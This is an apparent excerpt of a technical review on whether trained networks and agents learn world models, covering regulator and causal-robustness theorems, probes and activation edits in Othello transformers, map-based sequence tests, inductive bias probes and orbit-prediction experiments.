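This is a very weak notion of a model. A regulator that always does the same thing satisfies it, because a constant response is still a function of events, and that regulator is optimal whenever a constant response gives the most predictable outcome. A low-entropy outcome is also not necessarily desirable. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* gives the example of a thermostat that reliably keeps a room too hot to be useful. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, objects that the definition covers systems that use no internal model, so the theorem is not evidence that internal models are necessary.

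In 2021, John Wentworth proposed a repair in which the regulator receives some information, stores a summary of it, and only later learns which of several tasks it faces. Suppose someone reads a barometer in the morning and must later decide whether to buy a bet that pays one dollar if it rains. If the bet always costs 30 cents, they only need to remember whether the chance of rain is above 30%. If the price could be anything, they need to remember the chance itself, because any two different chances of rain call for different decisions at some price between them. Wentworth showed more generally that if the tasks are varied enough to distinguish every pair of possible beliefs about the system, the smallest summary that allows optimal decisions is equivalent to the correct probabilities for the system's states. The result depends on both the variety of tasks and the limit on what the regulator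 stores.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, kept the claim about every good regulator but changed the meaning of "model". An agent with internal state x acts on an environment with state y. It regulates successfully if there is a set of pairs (x, y), all of them acceptable, that the agent and environment never leave once they are in it. An observer can then interpret each internal state as a belief:

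ψ(x) = all environment states y that occur together with x in this set.

Virgo and colleagues prove that these beliefs always change consistently. If the environment's state is in ψ(x) when the agent acts and receives a sensor reading, the agent's next internal state corresponds to a belief that includes every environment state still possible. For example, a thermostat might keep a room between 19°C and 25°C by heating it whenever the temperature is below 22°C. An observer can interpret "heating on" as the belief that the temperature is between 19°C and 22°C.

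The theorem has no exceptions because the beliefs can be trivial. A doorstop has only one internal state, so an observer can attribute to it only one belief, which never changes. Virgo and colleagues also stress that the observer chooses the interpretation, and that one system can have many interpretations. Their theorem explains how artificial creatures can perform tasks without any apparent model. But because the beliefs can be trivial, it cannot show that a successful network has learned anything substantial about its environment.

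### Robustness to many shifts requires a causal model

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, proved a stronger result by requiring the agent to succeed under many changes to the environment. They describe the environment as a causal Bayesian network, which consists of a graph with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects, and the probabilities of each variable's values given its direct causes. The agent observes some of the variables and makes one decision, and its utility depends on that decision and on the environment.

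The changes are local interventions, which replace the value v of a variable with f(v), regardless of the other variables. For example, a local intervention can fix a quantity at one value, move an object by a set distance or turn every "yes" into "no". A mixture of local interventions applies one of several, chosen at random with given probabilities. The agent knows which change has occurred but cannot retrain. Its regret is the difference between the best achievable expected utility and the expected utility it achieves.

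The theorem states that if an agent's regret is at most δ under every mixture of local interventions, its policies determine an approximate causal model of all the variables that influence the utility. The error in the model's probabilities is zero when δ is zero and grows in proportion to δ while δ is small. Very weak causal links may be missing from the model if δ is above zero. Richens and Everitt make these assumptions:

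- The decision does not affect any of the environment variables that influence the utility. A doctor's diagnosis satisfies this, but a robot's movements usually don't.
- No single policy is best under every possible distribution of the environment's variables. Otherwise the agent could ignore all changes.
- The environment is not one of a few finely tuned exceptions. In one exception, a variable changes only how widely another quantity is spread, while the best decision depends only on that quantity's average.

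*Summary of Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model* gives an intuitive reason for the result. To keep the utility high whatever happens, the agent must account for how the direct causes affect the utility, how other variables affect those causes, and so on back through the causal graph.

Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents*, work through a small case that shows how decisions reveal probabilities. There are two variables, X and Y, each either 0 or 1, and the agent earns a point if its decision matches Y. (They describe the utility as a logical AND, but their calculation uses this matching rule.) Suppose that Y is 0 with an unknown probability p when an intervention sets X to 0, and that the agent then chooses 0. Now mix this intervention with one that forces Y to be 1, using the original with probability q. Choosing 0 is right with probability qp, and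 choosing 1 is right with probability 1 − qp. The agent should switch when the two are equal, at

q = 1 / (2p).

If the agent switches at q = 5/7, p must be 0.7. A similar calculation shows that Y is 0 with probability 0.1 when an intervention sets X to 1. Since changing X changes Y, the graph must have an arrow from X to Y. Nobody has inspected the agent's internal workings, only its decisions.

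Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find low-regret policies. Together, the results limit what any training method can achieve, including invariant risk minimisation. Data from a single environment can show how often X and Y occur together, but usually not whether X affects Y or Y affects X. If the correct response to some shifts depends on that direction, no algorithm can guarantee low regret under all of them without further data or assumptions. Adapting to new environments therefore involves discovering causes, even when the task is only to predict a label.

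The theorem's assumption that the agent's decision doesn't affect its environment excludes most agents that act over time. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, extended the theorem to agents whose actions do affect their environment, and showed how to apply it to sequences of decisions with incomplete observations. The algorithm in their shorter paper requires perfectly optimal decisions, complete knowledge of the utility function and of the variables closely connected to the decision, and no hidden common causes. It recovers the probabilities for every variable except those that the decision directly affects. In environments with several agents, access to one robust agent's policies is enough to learn the causal model, which can then be used to calculate the best policies for the others.

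### Competence at many goals

An agent may also need a model to achieve many different goals in an environment that never changes. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved this for environments with a finite number of states, all of which the agent can observe. The environment must also have at least two actions, fixed transition probabilities, and some way of getting from any state to any other. The world model consists of the transition probabilities, where P is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′.

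Goals are sequences of steps, such as reaching the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher. A goal can also offer a choice between sequences. Its depth n is the number of steps in the longest sequence. The theorem concerns agents whose chance of achieving any goal up to depth n is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Theorem 1 states that such an agent's policy determines an estimate P̂ of every transition probability, with

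|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the denominator under the root is 100 × 0.9 = 90. If P = 0.5, the numerator is 0.5, so the error is at most 0.075. The table gives this limit for other cases.

| True probability P | n = 101, δ = 0.1 | n = 101, δ = 0.9 | n = 1,001, δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.075 | 0.224 | 0.024 |
| 0.1 | 0.045 | 0.134 | 0.014 |
| 0.01 | 0.015 | 0.044 | 0.005 |

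Even an agent with δ = 0.9, which may achieve only a tenth of the best possible success rate, has a policy that contains a rough model if it can pursue long enough goals. But the theorem can allow an agent to treat a rare event as impossible. When P = 0.01, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the limit on the model's error is 0.015, which is larger than the probability itself. If the event would be disastrous, its probability could be the most important part of the model.

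### How choices reveal the model

The proof of Theorem 1 extracts the model by offering the agent bets on repeated events. Suppose that a worn button opens a door with probability P, and that a robot has to press it 50 times, returning to it after each press. The robot can achieve its goal in two ways. If its first action is to raise its left arm, the door must open at most k times. If it raises its right arm, the door must open more than k times. The robot can't influence how often the door opens, so it should choose whichever is more likely. (Each press takes two steps and the first action takes one, so the depth is 101.)

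The robot should bet on "more than k" when k is small and "at most k" when k is large, switching close to k = 50P. If P = 0.3, the chance of at most 14 openings is 45% and the chance of at most 15 is 57%, so an optimal robot switches at k = 15. Dividing 15 by 50 gives an estimate of 0.3 for P. If δ = 0.3, the robot may also choose the less likely option as long as it is at least 70% as likely as the other. It could then switch at 14, 15 or 16, which gives estimates from 0.28 to 0.32.

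The same procedure shows why models can fail to learn about rare events. If P is below about 1.4%, the door will probably not open in any of 50 presses. Even an optimal robot will then bet on "at most k" for every k, so it makes the same bets whether P is 1% or one in a million.

Richens and colleagues also proved that the policy of an agent that pursues only immediate goals puts no bounds on any individual transition probability. If such an agent is optimal and chooses action a over action b to reach a state on its next move, then a is at least as likely as b to lead there, but the two probabilities could be 0.9 and 0.8, or 0.02 and 0.01. Longer goals are more informative because the agent has to compare an event happening with it not happening over many attempts.

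To test the method, Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Agents trained on more data could achieve deeper goals, and the models extracted from their choices were more accurate. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so δ was 1 and the theorem's guarantee was uninformative. The average error in the extracted models still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n. Being good at most goals was therefore enough for the method to work in this small environment, but the theorem does not establish how far that result extends.

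### Random choices and incomplete observations

Theorem 1 assumes that the agent always makes the same choice in the same situation. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed this assumption in February 2026 for agents with δ below one half. At one half, an agent could choose between the two bets by tossing a coin every time and reveal nothing. For N attempts, which correspond to a depth of 2N + 1, the error is at most

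√( 2P(1 − P)L / N ) + 2L/(3N) + 1/N, with L = log( 2(1 − δ) / (1 − 2δ) ).

With 50 attempts and δ = 0.1, this is 0.121 at P = 0.5, compared with 0.075 for an agent that does not randomise. At P = 0.01 it is 0.049, nearly five times P.

Cifuentes also showed that much simpler goals are enough when the agent does not randomise. Instead of counting openings, the robot can bet either that the door will open on the next press or that it will stay shut for the next s presses. If P = 0.3, an optimal robot would rather bet that the door will stay shut for three presses (34% likely) than that it will open on the next one (30%), but would rather bet on it opening than on it staying shut for four presses (24%). From these two choices, we can infer that P is between 0.276 and 0.318. The error of this method shrinks in proportion to log n / n, faster than the 1/√n of the general bound.

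A further extension covers agents that cannot fully observe the environment's state. It holds even if every state looks the same and the agent can never tell where it is. Cifuentes explains that this is possible because the goals in the proof refer to the true states and have no time limit. After its first action, the agent can move at random until it has pressed the button often enough, and it may achieve the goal without ever finding out. It only needs to know which bet is more likely to succeed. If the goals referred to observations instead, an optimal agent might not need to know the true probabilities. Cifuentes notes that a penalty for taking too long might also invalidate the result.

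Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, address incomplete observation differently. They assume that the environment can return to its starting conditions, so an experimenter can recreate the same history and test the agent again. Agents that are optimal on a rich enough class of goals must then encode a model that predicts future observations. This is a weaker claim than saying that the agents know the hidden states, and it is closer to what an agent with limited senses could learn.

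### What competence does not settle

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no model-free route to general agents. This means that the policy of any agent with the required competence will contain the information in a model, even if developers did not build a model into the agent or train it to predict. A vast table listing the right action for every history and goal would satisfy the theorem as well as a planner would. Richens and colleagues accept that their proof does not show that an agent uses its model.

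The theorems also assume that an agent is competent over a wide range of goals or shifts, and they derive its model from that competence. Such competence is hard to establish because tests cover only some goals, so an agent that performs well in its training regime may not meet the theorems' assumption. MuZero, for example, learned a model that was accurate mainly for the actions it tended to choose, which is consistent with the theorems because it had only one task.

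Richens and colleagues show that an agent needs strictly more knowledge to cope with new environments than to achieve new goals in the same one, so even an agent that is perfectly competent at every goal in a fixed environment may fail when the process changes. Suppose a room's temperature and the reading on its thermometer always change in the same time step. An agent that knows how likely each combination of temperature and reading is after each action can plan for any goal in that environment. But those probabilities may not reveal whether the room warms the thermometer or the thermometer warms the room, so the agent may not know what would happen if someone held a match to the thermometer. The theorem about shifts does require the agent to know this, but only because it assumes low regret under such interventions.

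The theorems are more informative about failure. If a network's model of a transition is wrong by more than the theorem's error bound, it must fall short of the required success rate on some goal. If its causal model is wrong by more than the corresponding bound, it must have high regret under some local intervention. Researchers can therefore look for errors in a model by choosing goals and shifts where the right decision depends on the constraint they want to test.

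## How to test which constraints a network has learned

To test whether a network has learned a particular constraint, researchers need a process whose constraints they know exactly, such as a board game. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. A network that predicts moves may have learned which moves are legal on a given board, how a move changes the board, or an imperfect version of either.

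Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer to predict the next move in a game of Othello from the moves so far. Each move was one of 60 symbols, and the network received no information about the board, the colours or the rules. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal in 0.01% of positions from new games, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. A second network, trained on about 112,000 tournament games, had an error rate of 5.17%.

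The first result did not come from memorising games. Every Othello game begins with one of four moves, and the researchers trained another network without any of the games that begin with one of them. Its error rate was still 0.02%, on games it could not have seen. (Other openings can lead to some of the same boards, so the sequences were new but not every board was.)

### Reading the board with probes

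A probe can test whether a network's activations contain the board. For each square, Li and colleagues trained a probe to classify it as empty, black or white. The simplest version is a linear probe,

softmax(Wx),

where x is a list of 512 activations, W is a table of weights, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. This probe misclassified at least 20.4% of the squares, whichever layer it used. A non-linear probe, with a layer of ReLUs in the middle, misclassified as few as 1.7%. On an untrained network, the non-linear probe was wrong about 25% of the time. This control is important because a powerful probe might work out the board by itself from any activations that preserve the list of moves.

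In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found a simple representation of the board in the network, which had seemed to store it in a complicated form. They trained linear probes to classify squares as empty, "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move. The best probe classified 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with 75.0% for a linear probe that used black and white instead of "mine" and "yours".

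Suppose a combination of activations equals +1 when a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 when it belongs to the opponent. For any disc that keeps its colour, black or white, this number alternates between +1 and −1 each turn. A linear probe therefore cannot read colour from it, but a non-linear probe can, by combining it with whose turn it is. The first linear probe failed because it classified discs by colour instead of by whether they belonged to the player about to move.

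Probe scores can also sound better than they are. An accuracy of 99.6% means about one wrong square in every four boards, and the 90.9% that Nanda and colleagues found in the earliest layer they tested means about six wrong squares per board. An occupied square never becomes empty again, so a linear probe could find the empty squares from the list of moves alone, and only the colours of the occupied squares really test the network. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, found that a linear probe succeeds even on a single-layer Othello network, so success does not imply an elaborate computation.

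A probe may fail to find a variable for different reasons. *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions* (Vakalis, 2026) separates whether the training data and targets could identify a variable, whether a probe can recover it from the trained network, and which source of information the network got it from. In one simulated environment, a hidden coefficient determined how strongly an observed quantity depended on its previous value. Simple statistics of the input recovered the coefficient well (R² = 0.81), but probes found no trace of it in any of five networks trained to predict the next observation. When Vakalis trained a network of the same type to output the coefficient as well, a probe recovered it with an R² of 0.78. A second run succeeded only after Vakalis increased the weight of the extra task tenfold. The original networks could therefore have represented the coefficient,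 but using it would have lowered their training error by only about 0.3%.

Even when a probe fails to detect a variable, the network may still contain information about it. In another of Vakalis's experiments, a linear probe for a variable did no better than guessing, although information about that variable slightly improved the network's predictions.

### Changing the board inside the network

A network may contain information that it does not use. To find out whether the Othello network used the board, Li and colleagues changed its activations partway through a calculation. They picked a square, chose a new state for it, and repeatedly applied

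x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x,

where L is the probe's error when the edited board counts as correct and α is the size of each step. This is the usual training procedure applied to the activations instead of the weights. The researchers edited five layers in turn, because later layers would otherwise have picked up unedited information from earlier ones.

If the edited board had N legal moves, they took the network's N most likely moves and counted as errors the illegal moves included and the legal moves missed. Over 1,000 boards that can occur in real games, the network averaged 0.12 errors when they edited its activations and 2.68 when they didn't. Over 1,000 boards that no legal game can produce, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59.

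The network's predictions still followed the rule for legal moves on the impossible boards, which are a demanding out-of-distribution test. But the researchers supplied the board, so the test does not cover how the network updates the board after a move. Nanda and colleagues found some evidence about these updates. The network also has a linear representation of which discs have just changed colour. When they removed it for one disc, the predictions shifted towards the board on which that disc had not changed, and the average number of errors measured against that board fell from 1.69 to 0.49.

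They could also edit the network's representation of the board much more simply, by adding a multiple of the direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the activations. The network then averaged 0.10 errors when they changed a disc's colour and 0.02 when they removed a disc, compared with about 2.7 without the edit.

These edits show that the board representation affects the predictions, but the network may also have other ways of finding legal moves. Nanda and colleagues compared the earliest layer from which they could read the whole board with the earliest layer at which the predicted moves were all correct. From about move 30, the moves were sometimes correct at an earlier layer than the board, and this became more common towards the end of the game. This may be because the network has simpler methods for late positions, where most empty squares are legal moves. Editing the board representation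 still worked in the second half of the game (0.11 errors, against 1.99 without the edit), so the network was still using it.

Vakalis tested which of two sources of the same information a network uses. A parameter of a simulated system was visible in single images and could also be inferred from how the system responded over time. Networks given only one of these sources learned the parameter from it. When both were available, the networks obtained it from the images, even in a setting where losing the other source would have raised the training error more. A source's usefulness in training is therefore not a reliable guide to whether the network relies on it. To find out which source a trained network relies on, researchers have to remove each one from its input in turn. This matters because one source may stop being informative outside the training conditions.

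The result may also differ between networks trained in the same way. In a borderline case, Vakalis trained 20 networks that differed only in their random seed, and the information from the response over time passed the probe's threshold in nine of them.

### Many local rules

Researchers who analyzed the Othello network's internals in 2024 found evidence that it computes the board with many independent rules, each covering a small area. One neuron, for example, seems to respond when a particular square is empty, the next square on the diagonal holds an opponent's disc, and the one after that holds the player's own, which makes the empty square a legal move. The researchers could not rule out that the network also contains a single, more compact algorithm. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) cites this work as evidence of a "bag of heuristics" rather than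 a coherent world model.

The network's design makes local rules a natural solution. A person would follow the game by updating the board after each move. Nanda and colleagues point out that a transformer handling one move per layer would need as many as 60 layers, and this network has eight. It therefore has to work out many parts of the board in parallel.

If the local rules covered every case, the network's predictions would match the rules of Othello in all legal games. But unlike a general rule about trapping discs, which applies to every line on the board, a separate rule for each line is learned only from training games where that line mattered, and some lines mattered less often than others. Gaps are therefore most likely in rare positions. An error rate of 0.01% on random games suggests few gaps in the positions such games usually reach, but it is weak evidence about unusual ones.

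### Criteria for having a world model

Whether a collection of local rules can amount to a world model depends on the definition. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, a "World Model", propose one that covers only the representation of a state, not the effects of actions. Let w be the state of the world, α(w) the data that the network receives, and f₁ the part of the network up to some internal layer. The network contains a world model if there are simple functions g and φ such that

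g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w).

In the Othello network, φ(w) is the board and g is the probe. Both functions have to be simple, because a complicated g could compute the board itself instead of reading it from the network.

They add conditions to exclude trivial cases. The model is learned only if no equally simple function could recover φ(w) directly from the input. This may exclude even a network that predicts a long series of measurements of one changing quantity. By a theorem of Floris Takens, a long enough series usually contains an equivalent of the whole system's state, so the network may have done little to obtain it. The model is emergent only if no equally simple function could recover φ(w) from the output, which excludes a network trained to report the board.

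The model is causal if it determines some aspect of the output, and causally complete if it determines the whole output. It may also be local, meaning that it works only for some states of the world.

The Othello network's representation of colours meets most of these conditions. No linear function of the moves gives the colours in general, the network's output is only a set of probabilities for the next move, and editing the represented board changes those probabilities as predicted. But the late positions suggest that the represented board is not causally complete. Li and colleagues accept that real networks satisfy the equations only approximately, and that a world model can then explain only part of a network's behaviour. They give the Othello network as an example of a network that also relies on brittle heuristics.

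Under this definition, a program could predict every position in noughts and crosses without containing a model of the game, by using a table of all possible move sequences. The table would never fail, because the game is small enough to list them all. In larger games, no table could list every sequence, so a program's internal structure becomes a better guide to its performance on new sequences.

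### Different routes to the same state

Behavioural tests can also measure more than the accuracy of individual predictions. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues consider processes with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them, including board games and street maps. A network recovers such a process if the sequences it can produce from any point are exactly those the process allows.

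A network meets this standard if it is right about every possible next step, but it can be right about nearly all of them and still fall far short. Suppose players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until all the columns are full. A program that always gives every column the same probability contains no information about the board, yet it predicts a legal move in more than 99% of states.

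The researchers' tests build on the idea that histories with the same possible continuations share a state. The compression test takes two different histories that lead to the same state. The network passes if every continuation it allows after one history is also allowed after the other. A continuation counts as allowed if the network gives each of its steps a probability above 1%.

The distinction test compares two histories that lead to different states, using the shortest continuations that are possible after the first but not the second. Recall is the share of these continuations that the network also allows only after the first history. Of the continuations that the network allows after one history but not the other, precision is the share that are actually possible after only that history.

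The main experiment used taxi journeys in Manhattan. The map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 one-way links. Each training example gave a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions from one to the other. One transformer learned from the shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths, and a third from random walks. All three almost always gave valid directions for new journeys, and the one trained on the shortest routes found the true shortest route 97% of the time.

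| Training routes | Legal next turn | Location probe accuracy | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with altered lengths | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The networks trained on shortest routes did badly on every sequence test, although a linear probe could usually identify the current intersection from their activations. The result for the network trained on random walks depends on the probability threshold. If a network gives a legal turn a probability of 2% after one route and 0.5% after another, it fails the compression test at a threshold of 1%, even though it never rules the turn out. At a threshold of 0.01%, the network trained on random walks scored 0.79, 1.00 and 0.97, much closer to the scores of a correct map. The distinction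 scores of the other two networks stayed below 0.5 at all four thresholds tested.

To visualise the errors, Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a map from 6,400 routes that each network generated. Their algorithm kept the real intersections and used real streets whenever a route was valid. At an impossible turn, it added the new street that made the largest number of the following steps valid. The map for the random-walk network contained streets that ran in a different direction from their label and streets that passed over others. About 20% of this network's routes were invalid, because the starting points and destinations were spread more evenly over the city than in its training data. When the researchers put random errors into the same share of correct routes, the reconstructed map was much closer to the real one. Random errors alone therefore do not explain the network's mistakes, although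 the algorithm added the false streets and they may not correspond to anything stored in the network.

The researchers also introduced detours. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's chosen direction with a random legal one. A valid route to the destination always remained. The table gives the percentage of journeys that the networks completed without an illegal turn.

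| Training routes | No detours | 1% of steps | 10% of steps | 50% of steps | 75% of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortest, with altered lengths | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Random walks | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |

After a detour, a driver with a map can ignore the earlier route and plan from the current intersection. The first two networks had learned to plan from starting points all over the city, but they could not plan from the current intersection when the list of directions already contained a wrong turn. This is the practical consequence of failing the compression test. The third network was trained on random walks, which contain many such turns, so it had far more relevant training data.

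The same contrast appeared in the two Othello networks from 2022. The one trained on random games scored 0.98 for compression and 1.00 for distinction recall, while the one trained on tournament games scored 0.00 and 0.27. The tournament network's scores partly reflect strategy, because experts rarely play bad moves and the test treats a legal move with a probability below 1% as forbidden. Detours avoid this problem by testing only whether the network's own moves are legal. When 10% of moves were replaced by random legal ones, the tournament network completed 5% of games without an illegal move, while the random-game network completed 97%.

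### Learning a new task from a few examples

Another way to test a network is to train it briefly on a new task and see how it generalises. Vafa and colleagues (2025) call this an inductive bias probe. If the network has learned the states of a process, it should generalise on a new task about that process according to those states.

The researchers give every state a random label, 0 or 1. They fine-tune the network, meaning that they train it further, on 100 sequences with the labels of the states they lead to. They then collect its answers for other sequences, and repeat the procedure with 100 sets of labels. The inductive bias towards respecting state (R-IB) measures how often two sequences with the same state receive the same answer:

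R-IB = P( m(x) = m(x′) | x and x′ lead to the same state ),

where m(x) is the fine-tuned network's answer for sequence x. The inductive bias towards distinguishing state (D-IB) measures how often different states receive different answers:

D-IB = 1 − P( m(x) = m(x′) | x and x′ lead to different states ).

The published scores are rescaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. Both scores are needed because a network that always gives the same answer respects states perfectly but distinguishes none. The test depends only on which boards are equal, so unlike an ordinary probe, it gives the same result whether an Othello board is described in terms of black and white or "mine" and "yours".

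The simplest process the researchers tested was a lattice, a row of up to five positions on which an agent moves left, right or stays. They compared transformers with four recurrent networks, which update an internal state at each step. After training, the networks' top predicted next move was always legal on the five-position lattice and legal at least 99% of the time in Othello. The table shows the bias scores before and after training on next moves.

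| Network | Lattice R-IB | Lattice D-IB | Othello R-IB | Othello D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.35 → 0.57 | 0.75 → 0.80 | 0.23 → 0.63 | 0.99 → 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.46 → 0.78 | 0.72 → 0.92 | 0.44 → 0.56 | 0.68 → 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.27 → 0.48 | 0.74 → 0.68 | 0.71 → 0.70 | 0.84 → 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.26 → 0.57 | 0.77 → 0.87 | 0.30 → 0.68 | 0.93 → 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.24 → 0.62 | 0.79 → 0.86 | 0.47 → 0.65 | 0.90 → 0.69 |

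Scores on the lattice were high with two positions and fell as the number of positions grew, and the transformer consistently scored worst. In Othello, training did not improve the transformer's R-IB and considerably reduced its D-IB.

This result can be compatible with the linear probes that recover almost the whole board from an Othello transformer, because the two methods test different things. Nanda and colleagues fitted their probes to data from about 100,000 games, while fine-tuning used 100 examples and could draw on anything in the activations. A network can represent the board along with much else about the moves, and fine-tuning may use the rest. A low R-IB is good evidence that it does, because a network that used only the board would have to give the same answer for identical boards.

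A low D-IB is harder to interpret. Because the labels are random, two boards that differ by one disc are no more likely to share a label than any other pair. But a network that represents similar boards similarly will tend to give them the same answer, even if it can tell them apart. The scores also depend on the amount of fine-tuning data. With 10 examples, the transformer scored 0.86 for R-IB and 0.36 for D-IB, and with 500 it scored 0.58 for R-IB and 0.85 for D-IB. All the Othello sequences in this test came from the first ten moves of a game.

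Vafa and colleagues then looked for what the networks used instead of the full state. They suspected that the networks group boards with the same legal next moves, so they calculated D-IB separately for pairs of different boards with the same legal moves and pairs with different ones. For the transformer, it was 0.46 for the first group and 0.63 for the second. On the lattice, where the middle three positions allow the same moves, the figures were 0.63 and 0.71. In both settings, all five types of network had a lower D-IB for pairs with the same legal moves. When the researchers fine-tuned networks to output the whole board, many of the incorrect boards still had exactly the right legal moves.

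The grouping is only a tendency, since the networks still distinguished many boards with the same legal moves. Boards that share legal moves may also be alike in other ways, which would explain part of the difference. But the grouping fits what training rewards, because confusing these boards causes no error on the next move.

The researchers also fine-tuned the networks on three natural properties of the board, such as whether there are more black or white discs. Training on Othello raised the transformer's accuracy on that task from 75.4% to 95.6%, so it had learned a lot of useful information about the board. The researchers conclude that networks with better bias scores adapt better to these tasks, and report correlations of 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96 between accuracy and the ratio R-IB / (1 − D-IB). However, they omit the signs, and all three correlations are negative when calculated from the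 scores in the paper's tables. Networks with higher ratios tended to be less accurate, largely because an untrained RNN had by far the highest ratio and poor accuracy. The correlations are also negative among the five trained networks alone. These results therefore do not support using the scores to predict which network will adapt best to a natural task.

### Robustness from predicting the most common answer

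The most direct test of a constraint is to change the conditions and measure the network's accuracy, as the earlier experiments on pendulums and planets did. Such tests can also mislead. Zhu, Qiao and Ran (2026), in *Out-of-distribution Neural Inference in Dynamical Ising Models*, trained networks to work out which parts of a simulated magnet affect each other. The magnet had 12 units, and the average magnetisation m_i of each changed according to

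dm_i/dt = −m_i + tanh( (J/T) Σ_j A_ij m_j ),

where T is the temperature, J is the strength of the links, and A_ij is 1 if units i and j are linked and 0 if not. The networks received the magnetisations over time and had to predict all the links.

In the main experiment, 25 of the 66 possible pairs were linked, so predicting no links is right for 41 pairs, or 62.1%. Training used a temperature of 1 and between 10 and 50 patterns of links. On new data from the same conditions, a transformer was the most accurate of five networks, at about 90% with 50 patterns, and a three-layer convolutional network was the least accurate.

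On new patterns of links, the order reversed and the convolutional network beat the transformer. Its accuracy rose from about 56% when it had trained on 10 patterns to about 61% with 50. It was also more accurate at high temperatures, where the transformer's accuracy fell sharply. On accuracy alone, the convolutional network seemed to have learned something more robust.

However, the convolutional network did better because it predicted the more common answer, no link, for most pairs. With 50 training patterns, it predicted only about three links, both under the training conditions and at every other temperature. Placing three links at random would give an accuracy of about 61%, which is what the network achieved on new patterns. The transformer predicted between 18 and 23 links, close to the true number, but put many of them in the wrong places when conditions changed. Placing 18 links at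 random would give an accuracy of only 55%. Neither network had learned a general way to find the links.

Zhu and colleagues repeated the temperature test with 33 links, so that predicting no links would score only 50%. Several of the networks then predicted about the right number of links over a wide range of temperatures. The convolutional network's tendency to predict few links had depended partly on the proportion of links in its training data.

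A failure under new conditions can also be misleading. At high temperatures, J/T is small, so the links barely influence the magnetisations and the input contains little information about them. Even a network that had learned the correct relation might do badly there. The low accuracy on new patterns at the original temperature is better evidence of a missing constraint, because the links still had their usual effect.

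Comparing a network with a simple strategy that ignores the constraint helps to avoid both mistakes. The experiment with edited Othello boards included this comparison. Each edit changed the set of correct moves, and predictions that ignored the edit made more than two errors per board. A fixed preference for common moves therefore could not have produced the network's near-perfect score.

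## Transformers trained on planetary orbits

Johannes Kepler described the shape and timing of planetary orbits in the early 17th century, and Isaac Newton later derived both from a law of force. Their methods give the same predictions for an isolated planet, but only Newton's uses the force that bends the planet's path. A network that predicts orbits accurately may have learned something like either method, and its accuracy alone doesn't show which.

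### Continuing an ellipse or computing a force

In Kepler's account, a planet moves along an ellipse with its star at one focus. Its distance from the star is

r = a(1 − e²) / (1 + e cos θ),

where a is half the ellipse's longest diameter, e measures how stretched the ellipse is, and θ is the angle from the planet's closest point to the star. Kepler's other laws give the timing. The line from star to planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times, and the period is proportional to a^(3/2). To predict a planet's position, one fits an ellipse to its past positions and continues along it.

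In Newton's account, a star of mass M pulls a planet of mass m with a force GMm/r², where G is a constant. Dividing by m gives the planet's acceleration, GM/r². If r_t is the planet's position relative to the star at time t, its position a short time Δt later is approximately

r_{t+1} = 2r_t − r_{t−1} − (GM/|r_t|³) r_t Δt².

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line at the same speed, and the last term bends the path towards the star. In a hundredth of a year, the Earth moves about 0.063 astronomical units (AU, the average distance from the Earth to the Sun), and the Sun's pull shifts it by about 0.004 AU. Repeating the step traces the whole orbit. Two positions are enough to calculate the next one if GM is known, and with a third, GM can be calculated from how much the path has bent.

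Newton's and Kepler's methods make the same predictions for an isolated planet, but they differ when there is a third body. Newton's method adds a term for the third body's pull. Kepler's method has no way to include that pull, and the planet's path is no longer exactly an ellipse. The methods also differ after a sudden push, because Newton's method continues from the planet's new position and velocity, while an ellipse fitted partly to positions from before the push is wrong.

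### Accurate orbits and false force laws

Vafa and colleagues applied their inductive bias probe, which fine-tunes a network on small new tasks, to a transformer trained on orbits. The transformer had 109 million parameters and learned from 10 million simulated solar systems (20 billion tokens). Each system had one star and up to ten planets, and its training sequence listed the planets' coordinates at intervals of either a week or six months. The network predicted each coordinate by choosing one of 7,000 bins between −50 and 50 AU.

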